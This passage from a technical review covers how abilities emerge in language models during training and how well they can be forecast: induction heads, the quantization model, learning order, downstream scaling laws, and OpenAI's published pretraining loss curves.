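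Replacing all 16 attention patterns together restored most of the earlier checkpoint's missing performance. Replacing fewer had a weaker effect, so no single head was responsible. In the string task, one head had come to attend to the previous token and another to the token that needed copying. These are the two parts of the induction mechanism. The earlier checkpoint evidently had most of what it needed to produce the answer once the right information reached the right position.

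The researchers found the same pattern in three more tasks. The first was completing a word that had already appeared in the prompt, which even small models learned early. The second was continuing a numbered list. In the third, a sentence mentioned John and Mary, and the model had to identify which of them was receiving something. Before the change, one head gave considerable weight to "John". Afterwards, it gave most of its weight to "Mary", the right answer.

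Some success was likely, because the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt. As a partial check, they repeated the search with different strings in the 410-million-parameter models. On average, two prompts shared 6 of their 16 heads, compared with the one or two expected by chance. In one run, the overlap was barely above chance. The heads are therefore partly specific to the prompt. Different prompts for the same task also became solvable at different times, so a test averaged over many prompts would show a more gradual rise than the one-prompt graphs.

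The spacing of the checkpoints is another reason for caution. Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, so the 1,000 steps between checkpoints cover about 2.1 billion tokens, nearly as many as the whole period in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. A change that looks instantaneous in the Pythia graphs could have taken hundreds of steps. The experiment also tested only elementary tasks, on models with less than half a billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether harder abilities appear the same way in larger models.

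### Why some attention patterns are hard to learn

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues built artificial tasks for which they knew it. In the sparse linear-map task, the model receives 16 random binary digits and must produce 16 more. Each output digit depends on three fixed positions in the input. It is 1 if they contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The model has to learn which three positions matter for each output.

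A small transformer with one layer and eight heads learned its task one output digit at a time. Its loss stayed level for long periods and dropped each time it learned a digit. In the case the researchers examined closely, two heads switched at the same moment from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the right positions. The order in which the model learned the digits varied with the random seed.

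The steps are abrupt partly because a model that uses only two of the three right positions does no better than guessing. If the digits in those two positions are 1 and 0, for example, the third digit still determines whether the total is odd or even. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16, and training provides little signal that a model is close until it uses all three.

Learning became harder as the input grew longer, and the difficulty also depended on how many positions mattered. With 8 input digits, the model could learn any pattern. With 16, it had the most trouble when about half of the positions mattered, which is also when the number of possible combinations is largest (12,870). With 32, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single position or on all of them.

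A second task varied the length of the text while keeping the pattern simple. The model saw rows of coloured cells, each produced from the previous row by a fixed rule, and had to predict the next row. Each cell depended on only three neighbouring cells in the previous row, however long the rows were. The model took longer to start improving when the rows were longer, and with rows of 512 cells it made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the relevant cells, the delay before it began to improve fell to about 100 steps at every length. The same kind of help made the linear map easy to learn, and its loss then fell smoothly.

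More attention heads made learning faster on both tasks, until each head became too small to store the necessary information. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that heads learn independently, so a model with more heads has more chances to find a pattern. This could explain why larger language models acquire abilities earlier. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model has 48 heads, and the 410-million-parameter model has 384. But those models also differ in depth and width, and extra layers made the linear map harder to learn, so the explanation is still a hypothesis. The artificial patterns also depend on fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to find a matching token wherever it appears.

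### How many sudden steps make a smooth curve

*Effective Frontiers* accounts for a smooth loss by treating it as a total over many separately learned patterns. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, had earlier derived the power law from a similar idea, using three assumptions. What a model learns consists of separate skills or facts, each of which it either has or lacks. It learns them in order of how often they are needed. And the frequency with which skill number k is needed follows a power law:

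p(k) = k^(−(α+1)) / Z

where α is a positive constant and Z makes the frequencies add up to one. In the simplest version, each token requires exactly one skill. Its loss is b before the model learns that skill and a lower value, a, afterwards. A model that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of

L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

because only tokens that need an unlearned skill still carry the extra loss. For large n, an integral gives a good approximation of the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all the unlearned skills, and its value is n^(−α)/α. So

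L(n) ≈ a + [(b − a)/(αZ)] × n^(−α)

This has the same form as the scaling laws fitted to real models, with a as the minimum loss. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's total number of parameters, and the reducible loss falls as a power of that total, with exponent α.

Each new skill still lowers the loss in a step, but the steps soon become too small to see. Learning skill n removes about α/n of the remaining reducible loss. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent α of 0.083 in the Pythia models. At that value, the thousandth skill lowers the remaining reducible loss by less than a hundredth of a percent, although the tokens that need it improve all at once.

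The model also implies a threshold for each skill. With the same exponent, a skill needed half as often comes about 1.9 times as far down the list, so a network needs about 1.9 times as many parameters to learn it. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that a language model learned rare biographies only once they appeared often enough or the language model was large enough. Performance on a task would jump if the task needed one skill or several close together on the list, and would improve gradually if its skills were spread out.

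Michaud and colleagues built a dataset that satisfies their assumptions. In each of its 500 subtasks, a network must determine whether three particular digits out of 100 contain an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks are much more common than others. Networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a power law. This confirms that the mechanism can work. But the subtasks, like the linear map, are odd-or-even problems in which partial knowledge doesn't improve predictions, so the discreteness was built into the dataset.

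### Are the skills of language models discrete?

The evidence from real language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on about 10 million individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, as it would if they depended on a single skill, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens need several skills, but a gradual process would look the same. The study also used only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops may be differences between random seeds.

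Michaud and colleagues also tried to identify the skills. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, they calculated how a small change in each parameter would affect the prediction, then grouped tokens for which the effects were similar. Many of the groups made sense. One consisted of tokens that continued a numerical sequence, and Baherwani and colleagues later found that Pythia models learn to continue numbered lists abruptly. If the theory is right, group sizes should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result agrees with the theory but is too imprecise to support it strongly. Michaud and colleagues say their "riskiest assumption" is probably that skills are discrete.

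Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden changes within a single training run. They grouped examples whose loss changed at the same times, then split the loss further by the direction in which the parameters were moving. In a small model trained on three-digit addition, grouping by loss alone separated the digits of the answer by position. Splitting by direction also separated out the examples that required carrying a one. They also found interpretable groups in a model trained on English.

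This is good evidence that a smooth average hides skills learned at different times, but weaker evidence that each skill is learned abruptly, because the method dates a breakthrough to the point where improvement accelerates most, and every curve has such a point.

Other theories explain the same scaling laws with less abrupt learning. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law of subtasks from more basic assumptions about data, but suggests, based on its model, that networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the idea of discrete skills but questions the timing of their learning. It reports that the quantization model predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. Many gradual improvements can also add up to a power law,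 so the quantization model's derivation of one is not evidence that abilities are learned abruptly.

### Predictable order and unpredictable timing

If frequency and difficulty determine what a model learns next, different models should learn things in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* with ten models from four families, from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They used 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted an ability as learned at the first checkpoint where the model got more than 80% of the answers exactly right. Checkpoints were roughly 20 billion tokens apart.

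They compared the orders with Spearman's ρ, a correlation between rankings that equals 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the 45 pairs of models, ρ ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to came early. Changing letters to upper or lower case came next, then changing the forms of words, then translation, and finally harder tasks and many of the composite ones.

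The agreement depends on how one decides when a model gained an ability. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached half of its own best score on it, the average correlation fell to 0.53. They argue that a weak model can pass this mark without being able to do the task, which is a fair reason to prefer a fixed threshold. But a fixed threshold can also raise the correlation. Tasks that a model never learned all tied for last place, so two models that failed at the same hard tasks agreed on part of the order without having learned those tasks.

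In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it appeared before one part, and in 3 before both. If the order of the three tasks were random, the composite would come last only about a third of the time. But some of this pattern follows from the scoring. A model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, independently, will get both right about 72% of the time, so it will pass the 80% threshold on both parts but not on the composite.

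Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a composite task would develop, without using that task's own scores. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity over prompts it answered correctly, which gave a function vector like those Yin and Steinhardt studied. They estimated the composite task's learning curve from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. Across 26 composite tasks, R² averaged between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and the typical error was 7 to 20 percentage points. When they used only simple tasks, the error grew by 13.5 points on average.

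The figures are encouraging, but they describe a reconstruction more than a forecast, because the vectors come from correct answers and the model must already be able to do the task at least some of the time. R² here is also a squared correlation, so it can be high for a curve that has the right shape but the wrong level. Most learning curves rise, so any rising curve will tend to correlate with them.

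Abilities can appear in a stable order even when their timing varies, because much of what affects timing doesn't change the order. If one model learns everything twice as fast as another, both gain abilities in the same order. Random differences between runs also rarely change the order of abilities that appear far apart. Suppose that one ability typically appears after 5 billion tokens and another after 200 billion, and that a different seed can halve or double either figure. The second could appear anywhere from 100 to 400 billion tokens, but always after the first. Two abilities that typically appear after 100 and 120 billion tokens would often swap places. Liu and colleagues' tasks range from copying a string to arithmetic with several steps, so many pairs of abilities are probably far apart.

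Timing isn't always unpredictable, either. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for when induction heads form:

N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where N is the number of training tokens at that point, B is the number of text sequences the model processes between updates of its parameters, C is the length of each sequence in tokens, and T is a constant of about 570,000. Doubling B, for example, raises N by 55%. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The size of the model made no significant difference, and the results barely changed across three seeds.

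This seems to conflict with the random timing in the Pythia experiment, since completing a repeated string uses the same kind of heads. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that a model learns a procedure separately from learning when to apply it, which might explain the conflict. Repeated pairs of words occur throughout ordinary text, so every run gets constant practice at the basic copying step. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads depend strongly on how often and how reliably such pairs repeat. A model gets much less practice at recognising that it should copy a particular string of characters. If this is right, the more practice ordinary text provides for an ability, the more regular its timing should be. Nobody has yet tested that across many tasks and seeds. Barez and colleagues cite a study of 50 additional Pythia runs in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages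 whatever the seed, though a few runs differed substantially.

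## Can new abilities be predicted before a model is trained?

Whether anyone can forecast an ability is a different question from whether its curve is smooth. A gradual climb can follow a flat stretch that gives no sign of it, as in Du and colleagues' results on MMLU. A steep curve, on the other hand, can be easy to foresee. Suppose that a model's pass rate Q depends on training compute C as

Q = exp(−A/C^α)

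where A and α are positive constants. If α is 0.3 and the smallest model has a pass rate of 0.1%, then each tenfold increase in compute takes the pass rate to 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%. Many people would call that a jump. Yet log(−log Q) falls in a straight line against log C, so anyone who had measured the first two pass rates accurately could have extended the line and read off the rest.

The hard part is usually getting those first measurements. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, distinguish tasks on which existing models already beat chance from tasks on which none do. When scores are near zero, very different curves fit them equally well. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted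 a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%.

### From compute to loss to score

The best-known forecasting method has two steps. A scaling law first predicts the loss of the planned model from its training compute. A second curve, fitted to smaller models, then converts that loss into a test score. The second curve is often a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

score = b + a / (1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

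Here L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, a + b is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets the steepness.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's use of this method for Llama 3. Meta used the negative log-probability of the correct option on multiple-choice questions as the loss, rather than the loss on general text. OpenAI had earlier used a similar idea in one step for its GPT-4 forecast. The company fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. This probably worked because the negative logarithm of a pass rate behaves much like a loss. On some individual problems, larger models did worse even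 though the average improved smoothly.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested two-step forecasting on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They were particularly interested in over-trained models. For a given compute budget, about 20 training tokens per parameter gives close to the lowest loss, but developers often train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run afterwards. If M is the number of tokens per parameter, their law is

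L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η)

where E is the floor and a, b and η are fitted constants. Changing M raises or lowers the curve without changing the exponent, so a few small over-trained models can show where a large one will end up. Using a three-hundredth of the compute, Gadre and colleagues forecast the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter. They were off by 0.7%.

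To predict test scores, they fitted a curve relating the loss to the average error rate on 17 tasks. With a twentieth of the compute, they forecast the average error rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.05% of its true value, and that of the over-trained model to within 3.6%. The 0.05% was partly luck, because the forecast was off by 10.6% when they left the largest model out of the fit. They also chose the 17 tasks because models with about 154 million parameters could already beat chance on them by at least ten percentage points.

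Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the forecast error rate was off by 26 to 82%, depending on the training text. If the true error rate were 30%, a forecast off by 80% would be either 6% or 54%. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average over tasks, which helps with comparing two training recipes but not with predicting one particular ability.

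### Forecasting the score directly

Errors in the two steps can also compound. If accuracy rises by 30 percentage points while the loss falls by 0.1, a loss forecast that is off by 0.02 puts the accuracy forecast off by 6 points, and any error in the second curve can add to that.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, therefore left out the loss and fitted scores directly to compute. Their law, −log Q = A/C^α, is the formula from the start of this section. For multiple-choice tests, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero:

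Q = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

They carried out 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and used it to forecast the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on the word problems of GSM8K. In their comparison of methods, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7.

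This is good evidence that accuracy itself can be predicted over a short range and under favourable conditions. The researchers fitted the law only to runs that beat chance by at least five points, so it can't forecast when a model will first rise above chance. The law's constants also depend on the training data. In a second set of runs on ordinary web text, without the added code and mathematics, the models stayed at chance on programming and mathematics tests. All the models were base models, so the law doesn't cover what post-training adds.

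### Why multiple-choice questions are hard to forecast

Schaeffer and colleagues showed in their 2024 follow-up to the mirage paper that accuracy on a multiple-choice question also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options. Even a perfect forecast of the loss on the right answer may therefore not be enough to predict whether the model will choose it.

Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that the next model will give the right option of a two-option question a probability of 8%. The model will answer correctly if it gives the wrong option 6%, but incorrectly if it gives it 10%. The loss on the right answer is about 2.5 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The loss on general text is even less useful, because that particular wrong answer hardly ever appears there.

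Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options as well. They studied how these probabilities change together with the probability of the right option as compute grows, and think scaling laws for the wrong options may be achievable.

Krajewski and colleagues' success with whole multiple-choice benchmarks doesn't contradict this. Over a thousand questions, unexpected gains and losses can largely cancel, so the average can be predictable even when few individual results are. But they won't cancel if many questions share the same trap, such as the easily overlooked "doesn't" in Wu and Lo's question about heat flow. Scores on a test full of such questions could fall as models get larger before they rise.

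### Sampling until an answer passes

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* uses a sampling method called PassUntil to measure the rare successes of models that usually score zero. PassUntil samples answers to a problem until r of them (usually 1 or 2) pass an automatic check. If this takes K samples, the estimated pass rate is r/K. Lower pass rates require more samples, and a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 100,000 samples per success. The researchers stopped at 100,000 samples.

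They trained two series of models on different mixtures of text and code, and used the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the performance of one with 2.4 billion. They fitted a curve of the form exp(−c·N^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters, to each problem separately and averaged the forecasts. In the first series, the forecast pass rate on HumanEval was 5.987% and the true rate was 5.990%, a relative error of 0.05%.

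That was the best of four forecasts. The worst was for naming a film from a row of emoji. The forecast was 0.31% and the true rate was 0.26%, a relative error of 19%. A single curve fitted to the whole HumanEval test was off by 9%. The models were also close in scale. Since training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the target used only about two and a half times as much compute as the largest model in the fit.

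Some abilities improved faster than the formula predicts. The researchers tested eight BIG-bench tasks whose prompt examples follow deliberately unnatural patterns. On five of them, log(−log Q) fell increasingly steeply as models grew, so a straight line fitted to the small models' results would have underestimated the larger models' performance. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes in 100,000 attempts.

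One might expect tasks with several steps to behave like this, but the mathematics points the other way. If a model must get every step right, and the pass rate on each step follows the formula, then

−log Q = c₁·N^(−α₁) + c₂·N^(−α₂) + …

The terms with large exponents soon become negligible. The steps that improve slowest then dominate the sum, and progress slows down. Progress would accelerate if the model contained several mechanisms for the task and needed only one of them to work. In that case,

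−log Q = the smallest of c₁·N^(−α₁), c₂·N^(−α₂), …

and a mechanism that starts badly but improves quickly eventually overtakes the others. A curve based on two mechanisms did fit the five tasks better, though it also has more adjustable constants, and the researchers describe their test of the idea as superficial. If they are right, the successes of small models can be misleading, because they come from a different mechanism than the one that larger models will use.

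PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses among four options passes a quarter of the time, and that hides any small improvement.

### Fine-tuning and hints

Snell and colleagues get a signal from models at chance by fine-tuning them on the task. A fine-tuned model leaves chance level at a higher loss than one that only sees examples in its prompt, and the more fine-tuning examples it gets, the earlier this happens. The researchers describe the pattern with two formulas:

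score = B + A·max(E(D) − L, 0)

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + c

L is the loss on general text, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E(D) is the threshold loss at which the score starts to rise from its floor, B. The other letters are fitted constants. The researchers fitted the formulas to fine-tuned models, then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt to get the threshold for models without fine-tuning.

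They used checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to forecast the loss at which models in the family would start to beat chance, then checked the forecast against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true threshold. They also held back the best checkpoints to test how early the forecast could be made. It could be made with 4.3 times less compute than was needed to reach the threshold on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times less on a test of grammar and 1.9 times less on a test of common sense.

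The margin of 0.1 is generous for such a short range, since lowering the loss by that much can take less than three times the compute. Many of the forecasts were closer than that, however. The method is designed to show where scores start to rise, not how steeply they will rise. Snell and colleagues made one forecast that nobody has tested. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. They estimated that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters if Meta kept training on the same data, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion.

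Van Adrichem and colleagues leave the model alone and make the test easier. They show it part of a worked solution, either the opening or the whole text with some words hidden. Alternatively, they let a stronger "teacher" model influence each token. They then fit one formula to all the scores, with and without hints:

score = max(F, l + (u − l)·σ(β₁·log C + β₂·H + β₃))

H is the amount of help, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, F is the lowest score, l and u are the limits of the S-shaped curve, and the β's are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test. This works because help and scale have similar effects. On GSM8K, the models in one family scored close to zero until training compute reached about 10^22 operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7%.

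The largest model in that family, trained with 10^23 operations, solved 25.9% of the problems unaided. The researchers forecast this to within 3 percentage points by using the teacher method on models trained with at most 10^20 operations. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low after they added models trained with up to 10^22 operations. Across five model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

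Forecasting across a thousandfold range goes far beyond what Snell and colleagues achieved, but it had special requirements. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with the full solution in its prompt. The researchers also trained three copies of each smaller model from different seeds. When they used only one copy of most sizes, the average error over forecasts from different starting points rose from 3.3 points to 10.2, which fits the evidence that single runs can mislead. The main comparison also left out families in which no model solved anything unaided, so it provides little evidence about false alarms, where the formula predicts an ability that doesn't appear.

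### Combining models from different developers

Prediction is also difficult because most developers release only a few sizes of each model. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got around this by combining 77 public base models from 21 families. Some families gain much more from the same training compute than others, so the researchers compared the models by their scores on eight standard benchmarks instead. They analyzed the scores with principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted averages that capture most of the variation. Three averages captured about 97% of it, and these correspond roughly to general ability, reasoning and programming.

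Within each model family, the general measure rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. Across families, a sigmoid of the three measures predicted scores on other tasks. Ruan and colleagues tested this on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. They fitted the curves to weaker models and used them to forecast the scores of stronger ones. The root-mean-square error was about 6 percentage points for unscrambling words and for Persian-QA, 10 for two-digit multiplication and 11 for three-digit subtraction. Forecasts from training compute alone were off by 11 to 35 points. With many more models plotted, the supposed jumps looked like steep but continuous S-curves.

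They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They report that the forecasts held up, which is better evidence than a fit to models whose scores they already knew. The approach also worked for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. They used weaker models to forecast the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection of such tasks, with a typical error of about 1.5 points.

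However, these forecasts of one test are based on results from other tests. Someone has to train a model and run the standard benchmarks on it before placing it on the three measures. For a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster would first have to predict those measures from compute, which could add error. Ruan and colleagues recommend the method mainly for studying techniques applied after pretraining. For example, it is good at showing whether chain-of-thought prompting will help stronger models more than weaker ones.

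### How often forecasts fail

Most of these successes involve tasks chosen because they gave a usable signal. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend, or rose in a breakthrough that would have been hard to extrapolate.

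The 39% is not a general rate for language models. Gadre and colleagues' models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and some of the tasks may have been too hard for them. In another set of models, Lourie and colleagues found no trend on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. Gadre and colleagues' models covered a wider range and did show a trend. But a forecaster with only small models faces the same limits and can't tell which tasks will improve later.

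Small set-up choices also changed the results. When researchers measured loss on web text, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to do better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, than models trained on the C4 dataset with the same loss. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose cleanly in one group's experiments but rose and fell in another's, which offered fewer answer options. A law that fits one group's models may therefore not apply to another's, even on a test with the same name.

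Some predictions fail because the small models were poorly tuned. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found this for predictions of the loss. Before training, developers choose settings such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and small models are very sensitive to these choices. Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations per model size, they could see no scaling law. With 256, a law fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss at 268 million.

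Further extrapolation was unreliable even with careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, using a different sample of 128 runs each time. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart at larger scales, because small models give very little information about the floor. In the two-step method, any error in the floor carries over into the predicted score. They also rely on the loss as a guide to ability only while the training data stay the same. They recommend using small experiments to choose between model designs, which does not require predicting what abilities a given loss will bring.

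### What can be forecast, and how far ahead

The table leaves out forecasts that predict only loss. The range is how many times more compute the target model used than the models or experiments the forecast was based on.

| Forecast | Range | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues: average error rate on 17 tasks | about 20 times | 0.05 to 3.6% of the true value |
| Krajewski and colleagues: twelve benchmarks | up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average |
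| PassUntil: programming, dates and film titles | about 2.5 times | 0.05 to 19% of the true value |
| Snell and colleagues: where scores leave chance | 1.9 to 4.3 times | within 0.1 in loss |
| van Adrichem and colleagues: GSM8K, with a teacher | 1,000 times | within 3 points |

Forecasts are most reliable for a base model's average score on established tests, when smaller models trained on the same data already score above chance. Forecasts for models trained with about five to twenty times more compute than those smaller models can then realistically be accurate to within a few percentage points. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 covered a much larger increase in compute, but it was limited to programming problems for which OpenAI could measure small models' pass rates.

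Researchers can sometimes also forecast an ability that existing models lack, if the task has an automatic check, fine-tuning examples or worked solutions. These forecasts usually extend only to models trained with two to four times as much compute. Hints have extended the range to a thousand times as much for one benchmark in one carefully trained model family, but nobody has yet shown that this works for a model that was untrained when the forecast was made. Wu and Lo's Slice-and-Sandwich method, which uses trends on easy and hard questions, hasn't been shown to work for such a model either.

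Forecasts remain poor for single multiple-choice questions, for tasks on which progress accelerates, and for models whose developers change the training data or add new kinds of post-training. With all of these methods, someone must also choose the task in advance. If nobody has thought of an ability, there is no test that could show its first rare successes.

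## Do the abilities of frontier models follow their prediction loss?

Many forecasts of ability start from a model's loss, but outsiders could rarely compare the two for the most capable commercial models, because developers kept their losses secret. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published loss curves for several generations of their models. The curves describe base models, whereas the products people use have also gone through post-training. Much of the disagreement about what the curves mean comes from that difference.

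### OpenAI's thirteen base models

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the first curve in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most methods in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict or compress a very large body of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program can store a likely token in fewer bits than an unlikely one. At a loss of 0.91, text takes about 1.31 bits per token (the loss divided by ln 2), and at 0.76 it takes about 1.10.

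The curve shows the loss (also called log-perplexity) of 13 models from GPT-3.5 onwards. OpenAI measured all of them on the same held-out set of code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. These losses can't be compared with the 2.2 at which Du and colleagues' models began to beat chance on exam questions, because the text and the tokenizers differ and code is easier to predict than ordinary prose.

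Pachocki links new abilities to losses below 0.8 and near 0.76, and expects more between 0.68 and 0.70. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of breakthroughs could come in the algorithms used to train AI models, perhaps as early as 2027 and with AI contributing.

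The small gaps between these levels add up over a long text. A fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.76 lowers perplexity by only 4%, from 2.23 to 2.14, but it raises the probability that the model gives to a whole file of 1,000 tokens by a factor of e^40, or about 2 × 10^17. A small fall in loss could therefore matter a great deal for long tasks, if the improvement comes on the tokens that decide whether the work succeeds. The average loss doesn't show which tokens improved.

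### Are 0.8 and 0.76 thresholds?

The curve is weak evidence that abilities appear at particular levels of loss. It has only 13 points spread over four years, so each model may be much more capable than the one before it. OpenAI also changed its post-training over the same period, most obviously when it began to train models to reason at length before answering. The losses are those of the base models, before post-training, so an ability that first appeared in a finished model whose base model had a loss of 0.79 may come more from new post-training than from the loss.

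The levels were also matched to abilities after the fact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where on the vertical axis. Suppose that five successive models had losses of 0.90, 0.88, 0.82, 0.78 and 0.76 (invented figures), and that each had several new abilities for reasons unrelated to its loss. A graph with those abilities written beside the points would look just as convincing.

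A better test would be to take many base models with different losses, give each the same post-training, and check whether an ability appears at the same loss each time. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with its models.

The abilities that Pachocki expects at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 are a better case, because he predicted them in advance. The prediction would be stronger evidence if he had named a particular test. "Breakthroughs in training algorithms" could describe many results, and some of them would probably come from better post-training regardless of the loss.

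### The break in early 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how fast OpenAI's losses had fallen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast.

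The difference between the two rates matters for Pachocki's forecast. At 0.156 a year, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months, and a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 takes about six. At the earlier rate, the first would take nearly three years and the second more than three and a half.

But the earlier rate is an average over two very different periods. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, about as much as the fitted line falls from late 2022 to early 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. So the curve drops early, stays flat for a long time and then drops again. The flat stretch lowers the earlier rate, which makes the ratio of seven high.

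The second drop may still be unusual, because the same fall in loss removes a larger share of the reducible loss when a model is closer to the minimum possible loss. For example, if the unavoidable part of the loss on this code were 0.5 (an invented figure), going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove 16% of the reducible loss, while going from 0.90 to 0.78 would remove 30%.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation based on OpenAI's history. gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then finished a model code-named Spud around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, solving the pretraining problems let OpenAI use computing power it already had to train several larger models in quick succession. gw does not claim to know that this is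 true, but considers it the default explanation and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

On this account, the loss really is falling, but the fast rate is temporary because a backlog runs out. The alternative, which worries people more, is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, in which case the fast rate could continue or increase. There is less than a year of data after the break, which is too little to tell which explanation is right.

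### Whether the curve measures what it seems to

Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve itself may be an artefact of measurement. The blog calls this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. A small dataset is less of a problem here than in an opinion poll, because every model predicts the same text, so an unusually easy or hard file affects all of them. The bigger risk is that the text favours some models.

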